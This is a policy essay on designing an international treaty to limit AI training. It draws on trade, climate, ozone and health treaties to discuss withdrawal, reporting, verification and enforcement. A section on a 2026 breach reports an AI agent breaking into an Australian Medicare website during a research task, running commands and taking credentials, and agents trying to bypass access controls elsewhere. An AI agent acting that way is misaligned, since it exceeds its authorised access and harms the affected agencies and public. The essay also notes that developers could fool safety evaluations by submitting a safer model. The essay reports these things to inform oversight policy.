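Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have generally promised not to ban exports to each other and not to treat one member worse than another. A rule that denied chips to non-parties would do both. Parties to the AI treaty can give up their WTO rights against each other, but a WTO member outside the treaty would keep its rights and could complain.

One of the two exceptions the parties could rely on covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided that they do not discriminate unfairly between countries in similar situations. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp caught by methods that killed sea turtles, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. It accepted a more flexible version of the ban in 2001. A treaty open to every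 state, with an exception for outsiders that follow its limits, would therefore have a fairly good defence. No government has challenged the Montreal bans at the WTO, so the WTO has not ruled on the closest precedent.

The other exception covers essential security interests, including action in an "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government may decide for itself when this applies. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on goods in transit, a WTO panel disagreed and held that panels can check whether an emergency exists. Governments could more easily defend a ban on chip exports to a hostile military power than to a peaceful country that had merely declined to join the treaty.

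A ruling against the parties might not change much. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Retaliation is the greater danger. Barrett warns that trade threats become less believable as they grow more severe, because carrying them out also hurts the countries that made them. He also warns that other states may see the threats as illegitimate if the treaty is unfair. Barrett and Dannenberg's later paper, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), concludes that linking trade to a global public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each state would want to join if it expected enough others to join and could just as sensibly stay out if it did not.

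*Earth stewardship* describes a milder approach that William Nordhaus has suggested for climate, in which members give each other trade benefits that outsiders do not get. In an AI version, members could grant each other faster export licences and recognise each other's safety tests. Outsiders would have less reason to retaliate, but also less reason to join.

### Do stricter treaties attract fewer members?

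The climate treaties suggest that demanding commitments deter states from joining. Nearly every state joined the 1992 framework convention, and Barrett describes compliance with it as perfect, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require cuts, and the United States never ratified it. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* cites that failure as a prominent example of why the ratification stage matters. Most of the countries that did join Kyoto had little to do. Developing countries had no limits. Russia had only to stay at its 1990 level, and by 2005 its emissions were almost 29 per cent below that. After the American withdrawal, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify, which reduced the cuts they had to make.

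Barrett concludes from this, more generally, that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that improving one of these tends to weaken another. For example, if negotiators add penalties, governments may ask for easier targets to avoid ever facing those penalties.

The tobacco treaties follow the same pattern, since fewer than half of the convention's parties have joined its stricter protocol on smuggling. But the Montreal Protocol imposes strict limits and has almost every state as a party. By November 2026, 176 of its 198 parties had also accepted new limits on hydrofluorocarbons by ratifying the 2016 Kigali Amendment, even though the amendment's trade bans do not begin until 2033.

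Political scientists disagree on whether strict obligations reduce membership across treaties in general. The effect is hard to measure because negotiators usually soften a text until the governments they most want will accept it, so researchers cannot observe the stricter treaties that would have driven states away. The cases support the narrower conclusion that strict duties deter states that would lose more than they gain, and that payments or trade access can make up for the loss when it is moderate. The United States and China would lose a great deal under a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no other country has enough to offer them in return, so they would have to believe that the ban protected them before they would join.

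### Reservations

A state that objects to part of a treaty may try to join with a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its object and purpose. Other parties can object to a reservation, but there is often no court to decide who is right.

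Allowing reservations attracts members but leaves them with unequal duties. The Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the WHO tobacco convention all forbid them. The draft from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no article on reservations, so the general rule would apply. A government could then try to exempt its military data centres from inspection and argue that the exemption was compatible with the treaty's purpose. An AI treaty would do better to forbid reservations to its limits on training and its inspections. It could allow them on lesser matters, such as how a government must protect whistleblowers, where one state's exception would not endanger the others.

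### Withdrawal

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party normally cannot leave without everyone's consent. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows exceptions where the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, but the conditions are very strict. Most modern treaties avoid these questions by including a withdrawal clause.

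Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight arms-control and environmental treaties or pairs of treaties:

| Agreement | Duration | Notice for withdrawal | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan, which ended the treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, which ended the treaty |
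| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Vienna Convention on ozone and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | None |

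Finke says the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, but Article X of the treaty requires three. He finds that none of the eight treaties he examines defines a goal or condition that would end the whole treaty. Their exit clauses deal mainly with states that want to leave before the treaty's purpose is met.

The American record on the Paris Agreement best illustrates the harm easy exit can do. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement did not allow notice until November 2019, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left again a year later. The waiting period kept the country formally inside for nearly all of Trump's first term but did not make his government pursue the target it had inherited.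 Other governments learned that an American commitment might last only until the next election.

The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, and its first absence lasted less than four months. A similar absence from an AI treaty could do more lasting damage, because a dangerous model that a company trained during that time would still exist after its government rejoined.

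Governments can also withdraw to avoid a duty they are about to breach. Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its Kyoto target in 2005, and it left the protocol in December 2012, before the parties could hold it to account. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* adds that Canada pulled out of the UN desertification convention and an international timber organisation in 2013, and that in many countries leaving an environmental agreement is easier than joining one. This is true of the United States, where presidents have left treaties without seeking the Senate vote they needed to join.

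The case for easy exit is that some states would not join without it. Suppose a government thinks restraint is equally likely to cost it 3 or 9. In the three-member treaty it would receive benefits of 6, so it would end up with either 3 or −3, an average of 0. If it could leave once it learned that the cost was 9, it would get 0 instead of −3, and its average would rise to 1.5. The right to leave makes joining worthwhile, but the other two members bear the risk that the treaty will collapse. This argument has some force because governments are especially unsure about the future costs and benefits of AI.

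### A five-year term for an AI treaty

Finke proposes a limit on training computation that would expire after five years. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the deadline, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke would therefore impose the limit at once and leave the decision on how to lift it for later, whereas the 1985 ozone convention postponed limits until governments knew more.

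Finke leaves the conditions open because every candidate has a serious flaw. A period without AI incidents would be easy to check, but it would not prove larger models safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. A joint international AI project could replace the race between companies, but governments might never agree to create one. Progress in safety research is the most relevant test, but experts disagree on how much would be enough. Finke would require the final conditions to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.

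A fixed end date has its own drawback, because companies that expected the treaty to lapse could prepare large training runs and lobby against renewal. The fifth-year rule would favour them, since a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse to agree to renewal. If the limits instead continued until the parties voted to change them, that government would need other parties' support to end them.

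Finke would let a state leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. He derives the figure from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. Members would need to be free to respond before it caught up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. This notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

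The scenario is about how soon a member might need to leave, but the remaining members also need time to react. The United States and China already have large data centres, so if either gave notice, its companies could prepare their chips and code while the treaty still applied and start training the day it stopped applying. The other country would have had four months' warning.

The stricter draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires twelve months' notice before a state withdraws. During that time the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or disable them under supervision. Complying would leave it unable to build a frontier model, so a state that was leaving in order to build one would have little reason to comply. The draft also lets the remaining parties act against a former member, with military force as a last resort. Great powers are unlikely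 to accept a right to withdraw on those terms, and if they did, a departure could start a war.

Financial incentives are a gentler way to keep states in a treaty. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a scheme in which countries pay into a common fund and get refunds as they cut emissions, so a country that leaves gives up its future refunds. Parties to an AI treaty could pay deposits and get them back year by year as they passed inspections. That might persuade a middle-sized country to stay, but no realistic deposit would keep a superpower that expected to win a race for superintelligence.

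Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty suggests a better answer to Finke's scenario. It let a party exceed its limits if new warships built by a country outside the treaty threatened its security. That party had to notify the others, which could then expand in proportion. An AI treaty could let members raise the compute limit together once inspectors or intelligence agencies confirmed that an outsider had passed it. Members could then respond to the outsider without leaving, and the treaty could require a year's notice for withdrawal for any other reason.

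## What would states have to report, and how could it be checked?

A government that stops its companies from training large models will want to know that other governments have done the same. Treaties usually begin by requiring each party to report on itself. Some reports describe the laws and policies a government has adopted, and others give figures on the activity the treaty regulates. A few treaties also require a quick warning when something goes wrong.

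### Reports under the older treaties

| Agreement | What each party reports | Deadline | Submission record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco convention | Laws and policies on tobacco | Every two years | 142 of 181 parties in the 2018 round |
| Paris Agreement | Its next climate target | Every five years | 64 of about 195 parties by the end of September 2025, over seven months after the deadline |
| Montreal Protocol | Production, imports and exports of listed chemicals | 30 September each year | Nearly every party, though some are late |
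| International Health Regulations | Events that could become international emergencies | 24 hours after assessing them | Unknown, because nobody can count the events that states conceal |

Parties to the tobacco convention fill in a questionnaire about their taxes, smoking bans, advertising rules and health warnings. The convention's secretariat looks for gaps in the answers and publishes a summary. It has no inspectors, and the convention sets no penalty for a late or false report. A government can also truthfully report a smoking ban that nobody enforces.

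Parties to the Paris Agreement submit their targets even less reliably. Fewer than 20 met the latest deadline of 10 February 2025, and about 120 had submitted a target by the end of the Belém climate conference that November. A committee can contact a party that has submitted nothing and offer help, but it cannot punish anyone. Parties must also report every two years on their emissions and progress. Expert teams review those reports but may not judge whether a target was ambitious enough.

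The Montreal Protocol requires parties to report numbers, which are easier to check. Under Article 7, each party reports how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. The secretariat calculates consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and compares the result with the party's limit. One country's exports should also appear among another's imports, so the secretariat can look for mismatches. A party that does not report is in breach, and the protocol's implementation committee reviews its case.

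Even so, the figures reported under the Montreal Protocol missed a large illegal industry. Parties reported almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam, after 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China acted against illegal producers. Scientists could detect the problem because CFC-11 collects in air that anyone can sample, but a secret training run would leave no such trace.

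The International Health Regulations deal with emergencies. Officials assess an outbreak by asking whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. Each state keeps a contact point on call at all times. WHO may also act on unofficial information and ask a government to confirm it, which must give a first reply within 24 hours.

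This last power mattered at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website and from a disease-alert mailing list. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. The 24-hour notification deadline had not helped, partly because the 24 hours start only once a government has assessed the event. Governments also have a reason to delay that assessment, because other countries may respond to a warning by closing their borders.

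### What could states report about AI?

An AI treaty could ask for general reports on national laws, as the tobacco convention does. More useful information would come from four kinds of declaration:

- **Large training runs:** before a run starts, the state would name the developer and the site and give the planned amount of computation. It would send the actual total afterwards.
- **Computing sites:** the state would give each site's location, its owner and the number and type of its chips. Yearly updates would be too slow, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months. States would need to report sites before construction and correct the figures every few months.
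- **Evaluation results:** the state would report which version of a model the evaluators tested, how much access they had and what they found. Results that could help an attacker would go only to the treaty body or to other safety institutes.
- **Serious incidents:** the state would warn others within a fixed time and say what had happened, who was affected and whether the danger continued.

Most countries have no frontier developer, so their reports on training could be very short. The share of parties that reported would be a poor measure of how well the system worked. If the United States and China sent nothing, the treaty would still lack most of the information it needed, even with reports from 190 countries.

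### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent used an unreleased model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent found a way to run commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

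The company did not know about the breach for nearly eight weeks. It began reviewing old test and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, runs as follows in Australian time:

1. **19 June:** the agent enters the Medicare site.
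2. **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach.
3. **10 September:** at 2.42am, OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, provides for tip-offs from the public.
4. **11 September:** agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
5. **15 September:** they confirm the flaw and take the site offline at 6pm.
6. **19 September:** the prime minister's office learns of the breach.

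A rule requiring notice within 24 hours sounds simple, but its effect would have depended on when the 24 hours began.

| The clock starts when | Deadline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The breach happens | 20 June | Impossible to meet, because OpenAI did not know |
| The company records the breach | 13 August at the latest | Notice four weeks earlier |
| The company finishes checking the facts | Around 10 September | Little or none |
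| Australian officials confirm the flaw | 16 September | No earlier notice to Australia, but a prompt warning to other states |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company could make the same argument under any rule that let it finish investigating before reporting. The reporting period should therefore start when staff have reasonable grounds to believe an incident has happened. Under that rule, if Services Australia had acted as quickly as it did in September, it would have taken the site offline around 19 August, and the flaw would have been open to other intruders for about four fewer weeks.

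Notice came 83 days after the breach, and even under this rule it would have taken 55 days. To shorten that delay, a treaty would need a separate duty to monitor agents during testing and review the records within a set time.

Early notice also has a drawback, because first accounts are often wrong. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), said that the model had retrieved some. The company also apologised in that statement and admitted that it should have responded better. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said it would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but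 avoids full public glare* (2026). A treaty could ask for a short first warning and require corrections later, so that nobody had an excuse to wait for a complete account.

The health regulations place the duty to report on states, so copying them would not be enough. OpenAI is an American company, so the United States would have been the state best placed to report before 10 September. If OpenAI had not told American officials, the officials would have had nothing to assess and their 24-hour deadline would not have started. The treaty would have to require each party to pass a law setting a deadline for companies to report to the government, then set a second deadline for the government to pass the warning on. It should also name an official contact in every country, so that warnings do not sit in a public mailbox.

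Drafters would have to decide which incidents count. Services Australia rated the breach as low in impact, so a treaty that covered only serious damage might have excluded it. A test like WHO's would probably have included it, because the incident was unusual and could easily have happened in another country. OpenAI's review found that its models had also obtained data from two state agencies in Australia. At a fourth body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. States might reasonably want to hear about such failed attempts too, but in a monthly summary, since requiring a report on each one within 24 hours could make urgent warnings easier to miss.

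Australia has not yet settled these questions in law. The government announced on 10 November that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue (CNA, *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*). A new regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cyber incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). But the review behind the plan asks officials only to consider reporting deadlines, and it sets no rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Words like "immediately" and "rapidly" would allow the same dispute over when the reporting period starts.

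### Checking what states declare

A government could also send a false report on time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, divide the checking into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing work is what the state claims, and they must make sure that no large amount of work has gone undeclared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover much of the same ground and assume that well-resourced governments are trying to cheat. The main methods in the two papers have different gaps:

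| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Chips that disappear between the factory and a declared site | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the records began | Chips that can securely report their own location |
| Inspections | False counts of chips, and chips leaving a site | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are computing | Little, if states allow access |
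| Monitoring devices in data centres | Work that does not match the declaration | Runs split among small sites, and code written to fool the checks | Network taps, sensors and secure places to analyse the data |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false records and concealed tests | Violations by a small, loyal team | Little, though nobody knows how well they would work |

Chip records would begin at the factories. Inspectors would follow the chips to data centres, count them and leave cameras to check that they stayed there. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. Servers around the world could also check roughly where new chips are by timing their replies to signals, since a slow reply suggests a distant chip. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret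 key could make another device reply in its place.

The two papers describe compute accounting as a way to check what chips are being used for once they have been found. A data centre keeps a log of its work, and inspectors check the log by rerunning some of that work on computers that both sides trust. Power meters and other sensors help them estimate how much computation the site did in total. The inspectors then work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a banned run.

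A site with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs

10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 278,000 chip-hours

A strict limit on the size of training runs is harder to verify than a loose one, because small runs are much easier to hide. A site that would need nearly four months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with less than 4 per cent of one month's computing. To rule out the smaller run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the site's computing that month. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The strict draft treaties would therefore need finer checks than the ones in their paper.

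Other devices could help inspectors check what states report. Network taps would copy the data that passes between chips, so inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade most technical checks until researchers substantially improve them.

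Evaluation results could mislead inspectors if a developer submits a safer model for testing than the one it uses. To check, inspectors could run the tests in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and confirm that the same model runs there during use. Current chips may not withstand an attack by a government. The tests are also unreliable, so inspectors might prove that a result was genuine without learning whether the model was safe.

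None of the checks on chips would have revealed the Medicare breach, which happened during an ordinary internal run. Services Australia learned of it only from OpenAI's email. Some OpenAI employees knew by 12 August, so the news might have arrived sooner through a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple to set up, but using one would be much riskier for an employee in an authoritarian country. The treaty body should also be free to accept reports from victims and security researchers, as WHO accepts unofficial reports of outbreaks.

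### Trade and military secrets

Governments and companies have good reasons to resist these checks. A developer's code, training data and finished model may be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector could steal them for a rival. A data centre may also do military work. Even a power meter or network tap could reveal useful information, and an intelligence agency might try to hack either device. Baker and colleagues accept that careless verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power.

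One proposal would let inspectors learn whether a state has followed the rules without seeing the underlying material. The analysis would run on small clusters of computers that both sides had examined and could guard together. Both sides would also vet the monitoring devices. If a device could shut chips down as well as monitor them, several parties would have to approve its use. Smaller computing projects would be exempt.

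Scher and Thiergart suggest some checks designed to reveal less information. A chip could report its general area rather than its exact location. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but the groups could not efficiently work together on a large training run. The inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to any code. In future, an AI system might examine a secret model and report only whether it passed, but nobody yet knows how to build one that both governments would trust.

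Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections, despite the cost and the loss of control, because they believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. But someone with access to a frontier AI developer's code could learn how to build a better model, whereas inspectors can count nuclear material without learning how to design weapons.

The methods that best protect secrets are the furthest from ready. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the techniques they examine need years of research, and that physical access can often substitute for them until then. A treaty on large training runs signed in the next few years would therefore require the United States and China to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

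## What happens when a state does not comply?

Inspectors can catch a state breaking a treaty but have no power to stop it, so enforcement is left to the other parties and, in some countries, to the courts.

General treaty law gives the other parties one remedy for a serious ("material") breach. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. The threat works in trade, because a country that raises its tariffs can lose access to its partners' markets. It makes little sense when a treaty protects something everyone shares. Making more CFCs to punish a neighbour would have damaged the ozone layer further, and if one country trained a banned AI model, the danger would only grow if others did the same. The parties to several environmental treaties have therefore written their own procedures for handling non-compliance.

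### The Montreal procedure and the Russian case

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol ran out of time in 1987 and left the details of a non-compliance procedure for later, according to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*. The parties adopted an interim version in 1990 and a fuller one two years later. The text now in use, the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)*, works as follows:

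1. A party submits its doubts about another party in writing, with supporting evidence. The secretariat can also raise a case from the data it receives, and a party can report itself.
2. The secretariat forwards a complaint within two weeks. The accused party normally has three months to reply, and the secretariat must send the file to the Implementation Committee within six months.
3. The committee consists of ten elected parties and usually meets twice a year. It looks for the causes of the problem and an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation.
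4. The committee recommends a response. A party involved in the case may not help to write the recommendation.
5. The full Meeting of the Parties decides.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* sets out three kinds of response to non-compliance with the Montreal Protocol. The parties can offer help, such as money and training; issue a caution; or suspend a state's rights under the protocol, including its rights to trade in the controlled chemicals and to draw on the protocol's fund.

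The first formal non-compliance cases under the Montreal Protocol came from the countries in difficulty themselves. Industrial countries had to end nearly all use of the main CFCs by 1 January 1996. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland warned that they might miss the deadline, and planned to ask the Meeting of the Parties for five more years. The Implementation Committee instead treated this statement as a report of their own non-compliance. Victor doubts that any of the five acted entirely voluntarily. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, had money for new projects in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, but it wanted the committee to approve each country's plan first.

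The committee split the joint request into separate cases. Bulgaria and Poland seemed likely to manage on their own. The committee asked the other three for plans, found the first versions inadequate and asked for more detail. In December 1995 the parties agreed, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, that Russia should report every year and should receive aid only if it settled any questions with the committee. Russia could export the chemicals to other former Soviet states only if it made sure those states did not resell them. Russia had hoped to earn hard currency by recycling and exporting the chemicals and objected strongly, but the parties recorded a consensus anyway.

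Russia broke the rules in 1996, when it used 13,955 tonnes of the banned substances, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, although its use of the main CFCs had fallen by 41 per cent in a year. The parties responded in 1998 with the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*. As long as Russia kept to its plan, they would treat it as a party in good standing and it would continue to receive aid. If it failed, they would consider trade measures to stop its supply of CFCs. A month earlier, ten donor countries had promised $19 million to help close Russia's factories, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*.

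Russia also missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but it closed its CFC production on 20 December 2000 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XIII/17*). The donors paid the companies only after confirming that the factories had shut, and the World Bank committed to monitoring the sites for five years (edie, *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*). Data for 2001 confirmed that Russia had stopped making and using the chemicals covered by its plan (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XIV/35*).

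Russia finished five years late, which was the extra time it had originally wanted. But in return, the other parties made it open its plans to review, accept limits on exports and close the factories before its companies received the money. The procedure succeeded largely because Russia needed that money.

Victor found the same thing in smaller cases. By 1995 the committee had asked persistent non-reporters to explain themselves in 16 cases. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Mauritania reported almost immediately after the parties threatened to cut off its funding. Victor concludes that the "soft" approach works better with a "hard" edge, but a threat to withhold aid has no effect on a country that receives none. He also warns against designing the non-compliance procedure after the main duties are agreed, as happened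 at Montreal, because by then governments that doubt they can comply have a strong incentive to keep it weak.

### Kyoto, Paris and the tobacco convention

The Kyoto Protocol had a much tougher system on paper. UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism* describes a committee with two branches, one to advise and one to enforce. A developed country that exceeded its emissions limit had 100 days after the final review to buy enough allowances to cover the excess. If it did not, the enforcement branch had to deduct the excess, plus 30 per cent, from its allowance for the next period, so a country that was 100 million tonnes over would lose 130 million tonnes. The country also had to write a plan for returning to compliance, and it could not sell allowances in the meantime.

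Suspension from trading had some effect. The enforcement branch suspended Greece in 2008 over gaps in its system for measuring emissions. Greece fixed them and regained its trading rights within about seven months. The penalty for excess emissions was weaker because it applied to a later period, for which countries had not yet agreed their limits. A government could ask for a looser limit to offset the penalty, or refuse any limit, as Japan and Russia later did for the second period. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, cites research showing that a country could postpone the penalty forever.

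Canada escaped any penalty by withdrawing. Its exit took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before Kyoto's first commitment period ended (United Nations, *Canada*, 2011). Environment minister Peter Kent argued that Kyoto would not work because it did not commit the United States and China to any cuts (IISD, 2011). He also said that leaving saved Canada $14 billion in penalties (Maclean's, *Canada out of Kyoto*). Kyoto had no fines, so this can only have been an estimate of what it would cost to buy other countries' allowances.

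The Paris Agreement's compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". After most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new climate plans, the committee opened 208 cases, counting missing plans and missing progress reports separately (UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*). By July 2026, 45 of the 194 parties still had no new plan, and 12 parties with overdue documents had answered none of the committee's letters. The committee's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that members disagreed about whether to name the 12.

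In October the Paris Agreement committee named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea as having no new climate plan. UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, relaying Climate Home News, adds that about 30 countries still had no new plan, among them Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina. A country could stay off the list by answering a letter, even if it never produced a plan. Even this mild pressure took 20 months to apply, and it fell on two poor countries and one of the most isolated in the world.

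The tobacco convention has no standing committee to review individual parties. In 2016 a group of experts advised the parties to create one, with up to 15 independent members who would analyse every country's report, according to a conference paper from WHO FCTC, the convention's secretariat. The parties instead turned to a voluntary scheme in which countries review and support each other. The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control (2025), a campaign group, still describes the means of ensuring compliance as limited. When the parties met in Geneva in November 2025, they debated one member's draft decision on an "Implementation Review Mechanism", according to WHO FCTC's *Journal N° 4* (2025). Such a review could expose a government that ignored its duties, but the convention provides no penalty.

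### Do states need help or punishment?

In the 1990s the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually mean to keep their treaties. They traced most breaches to unclear rules, a lack of money or skilled officials, and the time it takes to change an economy. Punishment does little to fix these problems and is costly and hard to organise, so they recommended clearer rules, open reporting and practical help.

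The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may only show that treaties ask for little. They measured the "depth" of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings greater benefits, but it also makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger penalties. In a simple version of the argument, cheating does not pay if

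*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss that follows. Suppose a state would gain 4 by cheating, has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught and would then lose 10. Its expected loss is 5, so it complies. If a stricter treaty raises the gain to 8, the other parties need a penalty above 16, or inspectors who catch more than 80 per cent of cheats.

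Canada better fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's account of deliberate noncompliance, since it was rich, understood its target and had said since 2006 that it would not carry out the Kyoto Protocol. Russia in the 1990s better fits Chayes and Chayes's account of states that lack the capacity to comply, although its plans to sell CFCs abroad show that temptation played a part too. Under an AI treaty, a government with few technical staff might fail to notice a cluster of chips on its territory, and inspectors and staff training would help. The United States and China have the staff, so if either broke a limit on AI training, the breach would almost certainly be deliberate.

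The size of *G* then depends on what leaders believe. Leaders who expected superintelligence to give their government lasting control over its rivals would see a gain that no penalty could match, while those who expected to lose control of the system would see no gain.

### When courts enforce climate duties

Climate treaties do not give individuals a right to sue. Campaigners in several countries have instead sued their own governments under national law or human rights law, and used the treaties to show what that law requires.

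In December 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled for the campaign group Urgenda and upheld an order to cut Dutch emissions by 25 per cent, although no treaty had set that figure for the Netherlands. The court held that the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life and private and family life, requires a state to act against a real and immediate risk, including one from climate change. UN scientists had found in 2007 that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020, compared with 1990, to keep warming to about two degrees. Parties to the climate convention had repeatedly referred to that range at their meetings, and the court took the bottom of it as the minimum the Netherlands had to achieve.

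In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights applied the same convention in a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of older women. It held that states must set targets and a timetable for cutting emissions, and act on them in good time. Switzerland had failed to meet this duty, partly because it had missed its own target for 2020 and had not calculated how much it could still emit. The court rejected the claims of four women who had not shown that they were affected seriously enough, but it let the association sue on its members' behalf.

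| Country and year | Legal basis | What the court required | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2019 | European human rights convention | A 25% cut by 2020 | Closed a coal plant early and paid for other cuts; emissions fell by about 25%, helped by the pandemic |
| Ireland, 2020 | National climate law | A detailed plan in place of a vague one | Passed a stronger law in 2021, with limits on total emissions |
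| Germany, 2021 | National constitution | Clear targets after 2030 | Raised its 2030 target from 55% to 65% within months; loosened limits on individual sectors in 2024 |
| Switzerland, 2024 | European human rights convention | Adequate targets and a way to quantify remaining emissions | Parliament criticised the ruling; the government said its policies already met it |

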